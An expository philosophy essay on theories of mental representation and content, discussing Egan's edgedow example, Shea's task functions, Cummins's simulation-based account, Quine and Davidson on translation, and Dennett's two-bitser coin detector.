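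In the online discussion of Egan's summary of her book, a reader argued that the theorist's purposes must affect far more than the gloss. The theorist has to decide which of the many correlations between the frog's states and its surroundings are relevant, and he thought she could not do this without already interpreting those states. He said that even calling something a prey-catching mechanism is an interpretation, since one could describe the same events in purely chemical terms. Egan agreed that explanatory relevance is partly pragmatic and that theorists describe the capacity to be explained in terms of what the animal sees or knows, but she denied that the explanation must use such terms too. An explanation of why the frog catches flies can consist of a description of its cells, the things that activate them and the movements that follow. This reply works for the content of the explanation,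 but in making it Egan concedes that a theorist with other interests might have picked out a different mechanism to explain.

### Visua, Twin Visua and edgedows

Egan's most elaborate example is a thought experiment about two visual mechanisms, adapted from a 1989 paper by Gabriel Segal. Visua, a mechanism on Earth, computes the depth of nearby surfaces from disparities in the retinal image. Its states vary with changes in depth, or edges, so theorists describe them informally as representing edges. Twin Visua is a physical duplicate of Visua on another planet, Twin Earth, where light behaves differently. There the same states vary with shadows rather than the boundaries of objects, and tracking shadows helps the organisms see what is around them. The two mechanisms compute the same mathematical functions using the same algorithms and neural hardware, so Egan counts them as computationally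 the same.

In Egan's story, a theorist has written a successful textbook about Visua, and her editor wants a new edition to sell on both planets. The theorist needs a single content for the mechanism's states. Neither *edge* nor *shadow* will do, because the states do not track edges on Twin Earth or shadows on Earth. She invents the word "edgedow" for a more general property that covers both. The new edition sells badly on Earth, because readers dislike the vocabulary and need cumbersome appendices to find out how edgedows help anyone to see the furniture. The editor gives up on an edition for every planet and commissions a separate interpretation for each world, to accompany a shared account of the mechanism.

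Egan says that Segal, who believes in narrow content, which physical duplicates share wherever they are, would not accept her conclusions. *Edgedow* is not a narrow content, because a duplicate of Visua on a third planet, Triplet Earth, might track something that is neither an edge nor a shadow, and its states would not represent edgedows. Egan concludes that a distal interpretation is mainly a gloss that lets a theory address the interests of a local audience. A computational science of the mind intended for every possible environment would probably not assign anything like ordinary contents.

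The difference between Visua and Twin Visua by itself shows only that content depends on the environment, not that anyone chooses it. Their states track different things on the two planets, so Burge, who thinks that distal contents belong to the theory, would also expect the contents to differ. And by Egan's own standards, a theorist on Earth who interpreted Visua's states as representing shadows would be mistaken.

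Any evidence for choice must come from *edgedow*, because only on Earth could a theorist assign Visua's states either this content or *edge*. Egan holds that facts about causes and correlations do not favour one over the other. A simple example shows why she might think so. Suppose that on Earth edges and shadows are equally common, that Visua goes into the state for 90 of every 100 edges and 10 of every 100 shadows, and that nothing else causes the state. The probability of the state is then 0.9 given an edge but only 0.5 given an edgedow (100 of every 200). Given the state, however, the probability of an edge is 0.9 and that of an edgedow is 1. Selecting whatever makes the state most probable would therefore give *edge*, while selecting whatever the state makes most probable would give *edgedow*.

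The two contents also differ over errors. When a shadow on Earth causes the state at dusk, the state is mistaken if it represents an edge and accurate if it represents an edgedow. A realist about content could therefore say that the textbook's interpretation is false of Visua. On this view the author has only found a word that covers two different contents, not another content for Visua's states. Similarly, an economics textbook for two countries may refer to "the local currency" without implying that its author decides whether a banknote is a dollar or a yen.

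Egan's example illustrates what choosing a content would be like, but it does not rule out this response, because Egan assumes that *edgedow* is an acceptable content for Visua and the realist denies it. The realist must still say which fact excludes *edgedow* on Earth, and correlations alone do not seem to provide one. A realist might appeal to natural selection, since edges, not shadows, helped Earth's organisms to survive. Egan and Nicholas Shea disagree about an appeal of this general kind.

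Shagrir doubts that causal organization settles which function a system computes, because he thinks the specific content of the system's states helps to settle this. His doubt applies to this example too. If he is right, Egan cannot first establish that Visua and Twin Visua compute the same function and then ask about their contents. Shagrir also thinks that if content is only a gloss, as Egan believes, then computation is partly a gloss too, but Egan wants to say that computational structures are real.

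### Errors relative to a task, and Matthen's objection

Once a theorist has assigned a content, she cannot choose whether a particular state is mistaken. If Visua's states represent edges, a state caused by a shadow at dusk is an error. But, as with Marr's EDGE, the standard of error comes from the capacity she wants to explain. Egan's other example is an Ames room, a distorted room that looks normal from one position. A visitor misjudges the sizes of things in it even though her visual system performs its usual computation. This counts as a failure only because the system usually succeeds. If an organism's normal environment were like an Ames room, theorists might assign its visual structures no cognitive contents, so those structures could not misrepresent anything.

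In *Representationalism Defended*, Mohan Matthen (2014) defends cognitive content against this treatment. He first denies that Marr gave edges a proximal content. He reads Marr as holding that, in early vision, an edge is whatever in the scene causes a sharp change in luminance, and that later stages determine whether it is an object's boundary or something else. On this reading, the causes of the state are not too disjunctive to be its content, because they all cause sharp changes in luminance.

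Egan's example of a proximal content concerns zero-crossings and Matthen's objection concerns edges, so they are not discussing quite the same structure. But their readings would conflict in some cases. A speck floating inside the eye can cast a sharp shadow on the retina. The resulting zero-crossing is accurate if it represents a discontinuity in the image, since the image does contain one, but mistaken if it represents something in the scene. Marr's filter computes the same values on both readings. Matthen's reading also describes the causes in the scene by their effect on the image, so it unifies them only by mentioning the proximal link that Egan would take as the content.

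Matthen's main objection is that a description of how the visual system computes a representation cannot explain errors. The system may produce the same representation, whose mathematical content Matthen calls C, for a sphere and for a cleverly lit facsimile of one. The description applies equally well to both cases, so it cannot explain why the facsimile produces an error. He proposes that the perceiver's own responses determine the representation's content. People cup their hands when they reach for C-objects, and they expect C-objects to roll down slopes. If children in the Arctic, on the prairie and in the rain forest all came to respond this way without much exposure to spheres, it would be reasonable to conclude that humans innately treat C-objects as spheres. The content *sphere* would then rest on something in the visual system itself rather than on an outsider's commentary.

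He adds that this content would help explain what people do. Matthen thinks that scientists may want to say that people *take* C-objects to be spheres, because that explains why they cup their hands, although scientists could instead say that people compute C and succeed because C-objects are often spheres. He compares the two kinds of content with the biologist Ernst Mayr's distinction between how birds migrate and why they do. People identify spheres by computing C, and they compute C because detecting spheres is useful.

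*Explaining representation* (Egan 2014), Egan's published reply, responds to a later version of Matthen's criticism and does not discuss the sphere, but several of its points apply. Egan says she never made cognitive content depend on the theorist alone, because it also depends on the environment and the task. She repeats that facts about the environment do not determine which mechanism a theory describes. She also says that questions about why an organism has a certain mechanism go well beyond computational theories, and that their answers need not mention representation. For example, biologists can explain why some animals have compound eyes without saying what the eyes represent. She suggests that Matthen's real objection is that any genuine explanation of perception must include how things seem to the perceiver. She regards explaining that as a different project from interpreting computational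 models.

Egan's view implies that a theorist can explain the cupped hand without the content *sphere*. The visual state causes a certain hand movement, and the movement usually succeeds because C-objects are usually spheres. This explains the same behaviour as Matthen's account. His evidence about innate responses would still matter, because it would show how the organism uses the state, and Egan requires a content to fit that use. It might rule out some contents that tracking alone leaves open, but it probably would not leave only one. Cupped hands and an expectation of rolling suit oranges as well as they suit perfect spheres, so the responses do not determine whether the content is *sphere* or *roundish thing*.

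### Shea and unmediated explanation

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), the philosopher Nicholas Shea looks for a fact that would make the theorist's choice unnecessary. His theory starts from task functions, which are outcomes that a system produces across a range of inputs and conditions, and that have been stabilized by natural selection, by learning from feedback or by helping to keep the organism alive. Deliberate design can also give an artifact a task function. A component of the system represents a condition if the correlation between the two plays an unmediated role in explaining how the system performs its task function.

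Shea uses the frog to explain "unmediated". Suppose the task function is getting food. The triggering state correlates with little black things, but this correlation explains how the frog gets food only if we add that most little black things near frogs are nutritious flying objects. The state's correlation with nutritious flying objects explains this without any such addition. The role of the correlation with little black things is therefore mediated, and the state represents a nutritious flying object. This resembles Egan's reason for preferring the cat to the retinal pattern, except that Shea takes his reason to rest on an objective fact.

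Egan replies that favoring one explanation reflects a preference and not a fact. Flies, small dark moving things and nutritious flying objects all cause the frog's state, and she regards all three causal claims as objective. The frog exploits the correlation with small dark things just as much as the one with food. One explanation is more transparent than the others, but only because the theorist has already specified the task as getting nutrients. A naturalistic theory cannot use theorists' preference for transparent explanations to decide what a state represents. Egan thinks Shea describes the basis for assigning contents well, and that his theory is naturalistic until it selects one of them.

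Shea answers that his test concerns which conditions caused the behaviour to become stable, not which explanation is easier to follow. Frogs survived because there was a fly where they snapped, and the fly's being black did nothing to keep them alive. He compares a set of scales, where an object's volume may correlate with its mass, but only the mass tips the scales. He also discusses a place cell, a brain cell that fires when a rat is in a particular location. If there happens to be a black dot on the floor at location L, the cell may fire both when the rat is at L and when it is somewhere with a black dot. The rat's route gets it to the food efficiently because it starts at L, so the content is *at L* and the dot is irrelevant. Shea grants that it may be unclear whether the frog survived because the fly belonged to a certain species or because it was a nutritious flying object. He also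 says that an early visual signal in a real frog would probably have several uses, which would favour a content like *little black thing*.

On this point Shea has the better argument. Egan's three causal claims are about what makes the frog's state occur, while Shea's test is about what made the frog's behaviour succeed. The look of the fly causes the snap, but the snap succeeds because the fly's nutrients feed the frog. This leaves open why content should depend on the causes of success and not, as Neander's account of toads suggests, on the stimuli to which the cells respond. Shea's reason is that we want representation to explain successful and unsuccessful behaviour. That is an explanatory purpose, but it applies only once, when a philosopher decides what a theory of content is for, and not each time a scientist studies a frog. Egan's charge that Shea needs pragmatic choices is therefore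 more convincing against his theory as a whole than against its treatment of particular cases.

Egan also argues against Shea that his theory does not need content, even if it can determine what that content is. Shea argues that representations let us state patterns we would miss if we listed only an organism's inputs and movements, because many different inputs can come from the same thing in the world and many different movements can achieve the same result. Egan agrees that an explanation must capture these patterns. But she thinks, as she does about Marr's theory, that citing the correlation between an internal structure and the thing in the world is enough.

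Shea replies that correlations can sometimes explain how an organism reliably produces outcomes, but not why some of those outcomes count as successes. For that we need to know what stabilized the behaviour. Egan takes the standard of success from the capacity the theorist set out to explain. Suppose a physiologist shows a frog a dark dot moving across a screen and the frog snaps at it. If Shea's simplified account of the frog is right, the frog has made an error no matter what the physiologist is studying. On Egan's view, the snap is an error if the physiologist is studying how frogs feed, but not if she is studying how their eyes pick out small dark moving things.

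## Cummins: content relative to what is being simulated

For Egan, whether the frog is mistaken depends on what the physiologist is trying to explain. Robert Cummins also treats error as relative, but to what the system simulates. Once someone has specified what that is, the system either simulates it to some degree or does not.

Cummins also starts from a narrower question than most philosophers of mind. In *Meaning and Mental Representation*, Cummins (1989) asks what mental representation would have to be for one family of theories to be true and explanatory, those that explain thinking as the orderly manipulation of symbols. He compares this with asking what space would have to be if general relativity is true. He calls it naive to ask what mental representation is in general, because common-sense psychology, neuroscience and computer models of thinking may each use the notion differently.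 He treats beliefs and desires separately, since calculators represent numbers without believing anything.

### An adding machine and a bridge

Addition relates numbers, and numbers are not states of any physical thing, so it is puzzling how a machine can add. *Interpretational Semantics*, the central chapter of the 1989 book, sets out the standard explanation. A user presses a sequence of buttons (clear, a number, plus, another number, equals), and the machine shows a display. The machine thus pairs each button sequence with a display, and Cummins calls this pairing g. The machine *satisfies* g because button presses and displays are events in the machine. It *instantiates* addition because the button presses and displays can stand for the numbers that addition relates.

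An interpretation, I, takes each button sequence to a pair of numbers and each display to a single number. The machine adds if there is an interpretation on which

g(x) = y if and only if +(I(x)) = I(y),

where x is a button sequence and y is a display. There are two routes from the buttons to a number, and they have to agree. One can press the buttons and read off the number that the display stands for, or read off the two numbers that the buttons stand for and add them. If the user enters 2 and 3, the machine shows "5", which stands for five, and the sum of two and three is also five.

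Cummins calls this the Tower Bridge picture, after the bridge in London. The lower span is g, which leads from buttons to displays, and the upper span is addition, which leads from pairs of numbers to their sums. The interpretation is the towers connecting the spans. Egan uses the same picture in her account of what it is to compute a function.

The displays need only this match to represent numbers, though the printed numerals can make it seem otherwise. Suppose a factory mislabels the keys, so that each carries a number one higher than it should. Pressing the keys marked 3 and 4 produces "5", and pressing those marked 6 and 2 produces "6". By trial and error, a user would find that the machine adds if the key marked 3 stands for two, the key marked 4 for three, and so on. The key marked 3 therefore means two in the machine, although its conventional meaning is three. Cummins argues that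 we could not describe buttons as mislabelled, or a display as scrambled, if their meaning in the machine were their conventional meaning.

This is why he says that the machine represents numbers because it adds. He allows that in a sense it also adds because it represents numbers, but he thinks the more important dependence runs the other way. If archaeologists dug up a device that they knew from documents was an adding machine, they could turn its handle, but they could not enter numbers or read answers until they found an interpretation on which its changes of state are sums. In finding it, they would learn at the same time how the machine adds and what its states represent. A causal theory could hardly account for this kind of representation, since numbers do not cause anything.

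### Simulation and s-representation

Cummins thinks the same relation is familiar from mathematical science. Galileo used geometrical figures to study motion. If a vertical line represents time and a horizontal line represents velocity, the area of a rectangle represents the distance covered at constant velocity, and the area of a right triangle represents the distance covered by a body that accelerates uniformly from rest. A body that reaches 10 metres per second in 5 seconds covers ½ × 5 × 10 = 25 metres, which is the area of the triangle. Galileo chose this interpretation, but it is correct because the relations among the lines and areas match those among time, velocity and distance, not because he chose it.

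Cummins uses the term "s-representation" ("s" for "simulation") for the relation found in both the adding machine and Galileo's figures. A state s-represents whatever it corresponds to under an interpretation on which the system simulates a chosen target. He explains the notion largely by listing what scientists already accept about mathematical models. Intending to represent something is not enough, because believing that a linear equation represents free fall does not make it do so. S-representation comes in degrees, since models can be better or worse, and it is relative to a target. A linear model may fit one system better than another, but Cummins says it would be a misunderstanding to ask which of the two it "really" represents.

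In a computer, s-representation depends on the processes that use a symbol as well as on the symbol itself. A programmer may write a bridge-playing program and say that its symbol "Kclubs" represents the king of clubs. If the program plays hopelessly, Cummins thinks the programmer should say only that he meant the symbol to represent that card. The fault may lie anywhere in the program, and correcting it may not involve changing the symbol.

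On this view, misrepresentation is simulation that fails, but not too badly. Galileo's geometry doesn't fit mechanics perfectly, and no adjustment within the geometry he had would have made it fit. Cummins sees no deep difference between saying that Galileo represented mechanics badly and saying that he tried to represent it and fell somewhat short.

### Right about the images, wrong about the scene

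Cummins responds to the disjunction problem by arguing that a theorist can always replace a mistaken *cat* with an accurate *cat or large rat on a dark night*, and that this does no harm. A system that perfectly simulates one function under one interpretation may still imperfectly simulate a different function under a different one.

The mislabelled adding machine shows why. If we take its labels at face value, it adds badly, because every answer is two too small. It is also a perfect machine for computing n + m − 2, and with the keys reinterpreted it is a perfect adder. All three descriptions are true. Someone who bought it to do her accounts has reason to care about the first, and her totals are wrong whichever description we choose.

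Cummins does not discuss perceptual cases of this kind, but a simple device shows how his view would apply to proximal and distal content. Like Egan's Visua, the device finds depth from disparity, the difference between an object's positions in two images. It divides 600 by the disparity of each of two objects and reports the difference between the results. Objects at distances of 200 and 100 normally produce disparities of 3 and 6, so the device reports a gap of 100. If a prism placed in front of the device lowers both disparities by 1, the device receives 2 and 5 and reports 300 − 120 = 180.

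| What the device simulates | What the inputs stand for | Correct output | Output with the prism |
|---|---|---|---|
| A relation between features of the images, 600/d₁ − 600/d₂ | Disparities of 2 and 5 | 180 | 180 |
| The depth relations in the scene | Objects at distances of 200 and 100 | 100 | 180 |

The report is correct as a description of the disparities the device received, but off by 80 as a description of the objects. Without the prism, the device simulates both targets perfectly, so its normal performance gives no reason to say that it represents only one of them. The error can also be larger or smaller. With a weaker prism that lowered each disparity by 0.1, the device would report a gap of about 105.

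Philosophers who look for the one correct content will say that this evades their question. Cummins admits that it does, in a sense. He imagines a defender of a causal theory making a similar move, preferring an imperfect correlation with cats to a perfect correlation with retinal patterns because cats matter to the performance we want to explain. Cummins has some sympathy with the move, but he suspects that it gives up what causal theorists hoped to achieve. His own theory does not promise a unique content, so it gives up nothing. To explain why a robot that steers by the device runs into the nearer object, we need only know that the device's reports do not fit the scene. Their fit with the images is relevant if we want to know whether the circuits are working.

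Cummins's account fits the cat less easily than it fits a gap in depth. Geometry relates disparity to distance, so the scene has a definite function for the device to simulate. Cummins doubts that all thinking is like this. There may be no special laws about faces, for instance, and so no function from facts about faces to other facts that a face-recognition system could simulate. He concedes that if so, the Tower Bridge picture cannot fully explain cognition. Recognizing cats seems to be a similar capacity. If it is, it is unclear what it would mean for the brain state S to be part of a simulation of the scene, and not just a state that cats tend to cause.

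### What may count as an interpretation

Cummins can allow one state to have many contents only if there are limits on which contents it can have. If every system simulated everything under some interpretation, saying that a machine adds or that a device simulates depth would explain nothing.

Cummins first asks whether any one-to-one mapping could count as an interpretation. If so, every adding machine would also be a multiplying machine, since addition can be mapped one-to-one onto multiplication. To read an adding machine as multiplying, we would interpret each display as the product of the numbers entered. The display "4" would stand for four after we enter 2 and 2, but for three after we enter 1 and 3. We could work out what each display stood for only by ignoring it and doing the multiplication ourselves.

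Requiring interpretations to preserve structure is not enough. It rules out reading an adding machine as a multiplier, because anything times zero is zero, and no number behaves this way in addition. But x + y has the same structure as 2π(x + y), and an ordinary adding machine does not multiply by 2π. Someone who reads it as doing so is again doing part of the computation.

Cummins concludes that only "direct" interpretations should count, but admits, "I don't know how to define directness." It seems that an interpretation must not have the function we are looking for built into it, and must not ignore the system's inputs and outputs. But an interpreter could meet the first condition by using a huge lookup table to read products off an adding machine without multiplying. He could meet the second by multiplying as before but declaring that there is no answer whenever the display is "5", since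 he would then have to look at the display every time. Nor can Cummins rule out every interpretation that takes effort, because for many people, reading the results of a base-3 adding machine is as hard as adding.

The prism raises the same difficulty. For the device to be right about the scene, "180" would have to stand for a gap of 100. But the device also reports 180 when it views, through the prism, two objects about 117 apart in depth. These objects normally produce disparities of 3.5 and 11, but through the prism the device receives 2.5 and 10 and computes 240 − 60 = 180. The same report would therefore have to stand for a gap of 100 on one occasion and 117 on the other. If we allow this, the device never makes mistakes. If we forbid it, as Cummins does for the display "4", the device is wrong about the scene under any interpretation of its reports as gaps.

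To forbid the multiplying interpretation, however, we must assume that two occurrences of "180" count as the same symbol and deserve the same reading. Morris (1992), in *Beyond interpretation*, defends the premise that we can define a semantic type without using semantic terms only by stipulating which tokens should receive a uniform interpretation. Cummins had rejected this premise in an earlier exchange. If Morris is right, the interpreter supplies the rule that excludes the multiplying interpretation.

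There are bad targets as well as bad interpretations. Cummins describes a function that is just like addition, except that Richard Nixon takes the place of the number five. When the numbers entered sum to five, the value is Nixon, and adding a number to Nixon gives the same result as adding it to five. An adding machine instantiates this function if "5" stands for Nixon and everything else stands for what it did before. Cummins replies that "5" does not track Nixon through anything that happens to him in the world, and that the function is "cooked up". The first point does not help much, since nothing happens to the number five either. The second must therefore be what excludes Nixon, but Cummins admits, with some embarrassment, that he has no general account of what makes a target cooked up.

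Cummins argues that an acceptable notion of interpretation must exist, because the ordinary explanation of how adding machines add is correct and presupposes one. He leaves to others the job of "filling this hole or widening it enough to sink the ship." The argument is reasonable, since few people would give up the explanation of adding machines just because nobody can define directness. But it doesn't show that the missing notion is independent of interpreters. Cummins would like directness to depend on something like the complexity of the interpretation, not on how hard a person finds it to apply, though he concedes that his examples make it look "rather subjective and relativistic". If it is subjective, then what a system simulates depends partly on us even after someone has named a target, and his position is closer to Egan's than it first appears.

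### Why function does not restore uniqueness

Even if we allowed only direct interpretations and sensible targets, a state would still have several contents. A machine that adds single eggs also adds dozens, because 24 + 36 = 60 just as 2 + 3 = 5, so its "5" can stand for five eggs or for sixty. Cummins also mentions Gödel numbers, which logicians use to code every numerical expression as a number. Anything that computes a function thereby also simulates the corresponding function on these codes.

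Dretske and Millikan, in different ways, use function to narrow down a state's content. On this approach, a state has many possible interpretations, but its content is the one that fits the only way the system uses it. Cummins sees why this is attractive. Eggs and hollandaise sauce, the input and output of a recipe, could stand for something else, but they don't represent anything because nobody uses them that way.

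He has two objections. If "use" means use in a further computation, then a system uses a result when the result is an input to another step. We then have to ask what the larger computation that includes both steps simulates. An interpretation must now fit the whole computation, which does constrain it, but the whole also has alternative interpretations, for the same reasons as before.

Cummins argues that even a biological notion of "use" cannot distinguish between two interpretations with the same structure. The states of a trash-collecting robot, for example, simulate events in its surroundings, but they also simulate a numerical function with exactly the same structure. Both ways of describing the states pick out the same physical organization. Whatever causes the robot to survive or be copied acts on that organization, so selection cannot favour one interpretation over the other. Cummins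 adds that if we count the robot's surroundings as part of the system, the larger system also has more than one interpretation.

Cummins's argument shows that selection could not have favoured a robot that simulates trash over a physically identical one that simulates numbers, but it does not follow that selection is irrelevant to content. Shea's test is to look for what made the behaviour succeed, and the robot succeeded because there was trash where it reached. Numbers did not contribute to its success. Cummins's argument is strong against anyone who expects function to reveal an extra property inside the system, but weaker against someone who looks at the relation between the system and the things that explain its success.

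### Targets and error in the 1996 book

Cummins (1992), in *Conceptual role semantics and the explanatory role of content*, distinguishes what a representation represents from what its target is. Cummins (1996), in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, builds a theory of error on this distinction. "Target" has a different meaning here than in his 1989 book. In 1989 the target is whatever the system simulates, and it determines the content. In 1996 the target is what a representation is aimed at on a particular occasion, and the content can be something else.

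Cummins gives the example of a chess program looking ahead in an endgame. It considers a series of moves and needs a description of the position that would result. By mistake it describes a different position, a stalemate, and so rejects a move. The target is the position that would result from the moves, and the content is the stalemate. "Error lives in the gap between target and content", Cummins writes, so whatever fixes the content must be independent of whatever fixes the target. He thinks causal theories have trouble with error because they define a state's content as the thing it is applied to when all goes well, and then have to explain what counts as going well.

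On Cummins's account, the function of the mechanism that produces a representation determines the representation's target. For example, a chess program may have a variable called CURRENT_POSITION. The target of any description stored there is the current position, because the rest of the program uses it as a description of that position. Cummins calls a mechanism with such a function an intender, though he does not think it has conscious intentions. He suggests that the visual system might have the function of representing the layout of nearby objects. If so, its target on a given occasion is the actual layout in front of the viewer.

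This settles the prism case more definitely than the 1989 theory does. If the stereo device has the function of representing depth in the scene, its target is a gap of 100 and its report of 180 is an error. The report fits the images, but they are not the device's target. Similarly, if S has the function of representing what is in front of the viewer, its target on the dark night is a scene with a rat, and S is an error if its content is a scene with a cat.

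*More about Error*, the book's third chapter, distinguishes forced from unforced errors. An error is forced if the system has no representation that would have been right, as when someone tries to colour every possible map with only three colours. The stereo device's error with the prism is unforced, because the device can report a gap of 100 and does so without the prism. The chapter also distinguishes accuracy from effectiveness. A fast visual system that often mistakes crows for hawks may serve a field mouse better than a slow one that makes fewer mistakes overall. Cummins argues that if content were whatever made behaviour effective, we could not say that the mouse does well with inaccurate representations.

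In his 1996 book, Cummins still allows content to be non-unique. He grounds it in isomorphism, a one-to-one mapping between the objects and relations of two structures in which corresponding relations hold among corresponding objects. Johnson (2002), in *Structural Semantics*, a dissertation on Cummins's theory, quotes him as saying that, on this basis, "representational content is never unique." Cummins illustrates this with a toy car that steers by a slit in a card. A pin follows the slit as the card moves through the car, and if the slit matches the turns of a maze, the car gets through. If someone inserts the card upside down, every left becomes a right and the car fails, but the slit still corresponds to the maze, with left turns in one paired with right turns in the other. Cummins says that a wrongly oriented map contains the correct information and is not at fault for the failure to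 reach the destination. In 1989 he had held that a bug elsewhere in a program could stop its symbols from representing what the programmer meant, but by 1996 he held that failing to use a representation properly does not change its content.

Cummins thinks non-unique content is harmless because the explanation depends on whether content matches target. A map may fit many places, but a traveller only needs to know how well it fits the place she is in. Johnson objects that we cannot tell whether a representation's content matches its target unless we can say which structure is its content. Cummins could answer that we need only ask whether the target is among the structures the representation fits. But this answer works only if there are limits on what counts as fitting. Suppose the two positions in the chess example involve the same pieces. A mapping that shuffled the squares of the board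 would then pair the mistaken description with the right position, and there would be no error. The mapping has to preserve relations such as adjacency between squares, and something has to determine which relations count, which is the problem of direct interpretation again.

Artiga (2024), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, traces much of the appeal of theories of structural representation to an analogy with maps, for which he cites Cummins's 1996 book. According to *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation*, isomorphism alone is too liberal a condition, and it can contribute to content only if the system uses it. This makes content depend partly on use, which Cummins wanted to avoid. Isaac (2019) suggests that we should understand philosophers, psychologists and physicists as speaking allegorically when they appeal to isomorphism, a technical term from mathematics.

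Cummins's theory needs purpose as well as isomorphism, because isomorphism supplies only the content, while function fixes the target. Johnson describes a program she wrote to average five grades. The grades added up to 379, so the average was 75.8, but a faulty loop made the program divide by six and report about 63.2. If the function of the final step is simply the mathematical function it computes, then its function is to divide by six, and the program made no error. It made an error only because its function was to find the average, and it had that function because Johnson wrote it for that purpose. Organisms have no programmer, so for them the purpose presumably has to come from biology.

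Cummins's 1989 argument about the robot then becomes awkward for him. If selection cannot favour simulating trash over simulating numbers, it is hard to see how it could give a mechanism the function of representing trash rather than numbers. He could reply, as Shea would, that the trash, not the numbers, explains the robot's success. But if that fact can fix the target, it might also fix the content, and there would then be less reason to accept that content is never unique.

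## Dennett and the claim that nothing settles the matter

Cummins allows a state to have several contents at once, each relative to a target. Dennett makes the more radical claim that when two contents compete for the same state, there may be no right answer about which one it has, even after an interpreter has collected every relevant fact. He took this idea largely from Quine's work on translation, which also led to a dispute about proximal and distal causes.

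### Quine and Davidson on where to put the stimulus

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagines a linguist translating a language completely unknown to her. When a rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit" and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions and noting whether the speaker assents or dissents. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine thought she could have no other evidence, because there is nothing more to linguistic meaning than what people can observe in one another's behaviour. Vilardo (2025), in *Between the Proximal and the Distal*, connects this with Quine's view that people learn words when others point things out to them and reward or punish what they say.

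The linguist also needs to know what prompts the speaker to assent. Quine's answer was proximal. He held that patterns of stimulation at the senses, such as the light that falls on the eye, prompt assent. He defined a sentence's stimulus meaning as the set of stimulations that prompt assent to it or dissent from it. "Gavagai" and "Lo, a rabbit" match if they have the same stimulus meaning. Quine argued that, according to science itself, information about the world reaches people only through their sensory receptors. His choice also fits how people assent, since a convincing toy rabbit would prompt assent to "Gavagai" as reliably as a real one, and a real rabbit in deep shade might not prompt it at all. Quine used stimulations to show which sentences match, not what they are about, so he did not think that the speaker was talking about his own eyes.

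Quine's student Donald Davidson argued in "Meaning, Truth and Evidence" (1990) that the stimulus should be distal, in this case the rabbit itself, because both people can see and respond to it. As Greimann (2005) explains in *Davidson's Criticism of the proximal theory of meaning*, Davidson objected that on Quine's view a linguist could interpret a speaker correctly and still find the speaker wrong about nearly everything.

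The two views can lead to different translations. Suppose a speaker's eyes differ from the linguist's, so that a rat produces in her the pattern of stimulation that a cat produces in him. She says "Mog" when and only when she sees a rat. If the linguist matches stimulations, he should translate "Mog" as "Lo, a cat", and she is wrong every time she says it. If he matches objects, he should translate it as "Lo, a rat", and she is right every time. If her eyes differ in the same way for most other things, the proximal translation makes most of her simple sentences about her surroundings false, even though it is correct by Quine's standard. She could not discover this by attending to her own stimulations, so Davidson thought that the proximal view led to radical scepticism about whether anyone's beliefs fit the world.

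According to *Davidson and Quine's empiricism*, Davidson also denied that a stimulation could justify someone in accepting a sentence, even if the stimulation normally causes her to accept it. Greimann thinks Davidson's argument from scepticism fails but the proximal theory is still untenable, because it implies that the truth of "Snow is white" depends entirely on the speaker and not on snow.

Treating the rabbit itself as the stimulus still does not produce a unique translation. Another linguist could translate "Gavagai" as "Lo, an undetached rabbit part", since every rabbit has such parts and the speaker would assent on exactly the same occasions. George (2004) notes that for Quine the only facts about meaning are facts about how people use language, and that Quine thought these too few to guarantee a unique translation. George doubts that Quine ever found an account of use that could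 do everything he wanted, or that variations inspired by Davidson succeed. Davidson agreed that rival interpretations would always remain. Dennett extended the point from sentences to the states of machines, animals and people.

### A coin detector in Panama

Dennett's main example is a soft-drink machine built in the United States, with a coin-checking device he calls a two-bitser, because "two bits" is American slang for a quarter. When someone inserts a quarter, the two-bitser normally goes into a state that Dennett calls Q, and we might say that Q means "genuine U.S. quarter here now". The device sometimes makes mistakes. It goes into Q when someone inserts a certain kind of metal slug, and it sometimes rejects good quarters. The physics of the device explains its response to slugs just as well as its response to quarters. According to Dennett, only the shared intentions of the people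 who design, own and use the device make it a quarter detector rather than a quarter-or-slug detector.

Now suppose someone ships the two-bitser to Panama and installs it in a drinks machine. Panama's quarter-balboa looks different from a U.S. quarter, but Dennett learned from a coin dealer that quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 had the same weight, thickness, diameter and material, because American mints struck them from the same stock. The two-bitser accepts them by going into the same physical state that U.S. quarters caused before. But U.S. quarters now count as slugs, so the state is mistaken when a quarter causes it and accurate when a quarter-balboa does, although nothing inside the device has changed.

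Dennett asks what the two-bitser's state means the first time it accepts a coin in Panama. He says that if the local Pepsi-Cola franchise holder chose the device because it could detect quarter-balboas, the first acceptance is correct. This holds even if the new owner forgot to reset a counter that had recorded more than 1.4 million coins in the United States. If someone shipped the device by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing, though the state may acquire a meaning as soon as someone sees a use for the device.

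The example is also about proximal and distal content. We could say that Q means only that a disc of a certain weight, thickness, diameter and material is in the slot. On this reading, the device makes no mistake with any disc that has those properties, in either country. Dennett says that we interpret Q as being about quarters because we understand why people build and install such devices.

### The same rules for people

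Dennett first raised this kind of example in a discussion with Fodor in 1985, and Fodor told him it was irrelevant. On Fodor's view, an artifact has only derived intentionality, meaning that its states are about things only because people use it in a certain way. People's thoughts, he holds, have original intentionality, which does not come from anyone else's purposes. Dennett denies this difference and claims that the same pragmatic rules of interpretation apply to people as to the two-bitser.

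Dennett imagines that Jones, who lives on Earth, looks out of the window and thinks he sees a horse. On Twin Earth there are schmorses, which look just like horses but belong to a different species. Suppose someone takes Jones to Twin Earth and shows him a schmorse. Believers in original intentionality hold that Jones must either mistakenly believe that he sees a horse or correctly believe that he sees a schmorse. Dennett thinks there need be no fact about which state Jones is in, any more than there need be one about the two-bitser.

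He supports this claim with a story about someone who wants to live until the year 2401 and builds a robot to protect his hibernating body until then. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and revise its plans, and it might form alliances with other robots. If artifacts can have only derived intentionality, the robot's intentionality comes entirely from its builder's purposes. But Dennett argues that human beings are in the same position. Natural selection built them, in effect, to protect and transmit their genes, so their intentionality is as derived as the robot's. Selection represents nothing, so it has no intentions we could consult. Dennett concludes that when two accounts of what something is for are equally well supported, neither is the correct one, and that the same holds for accounts of what it means.

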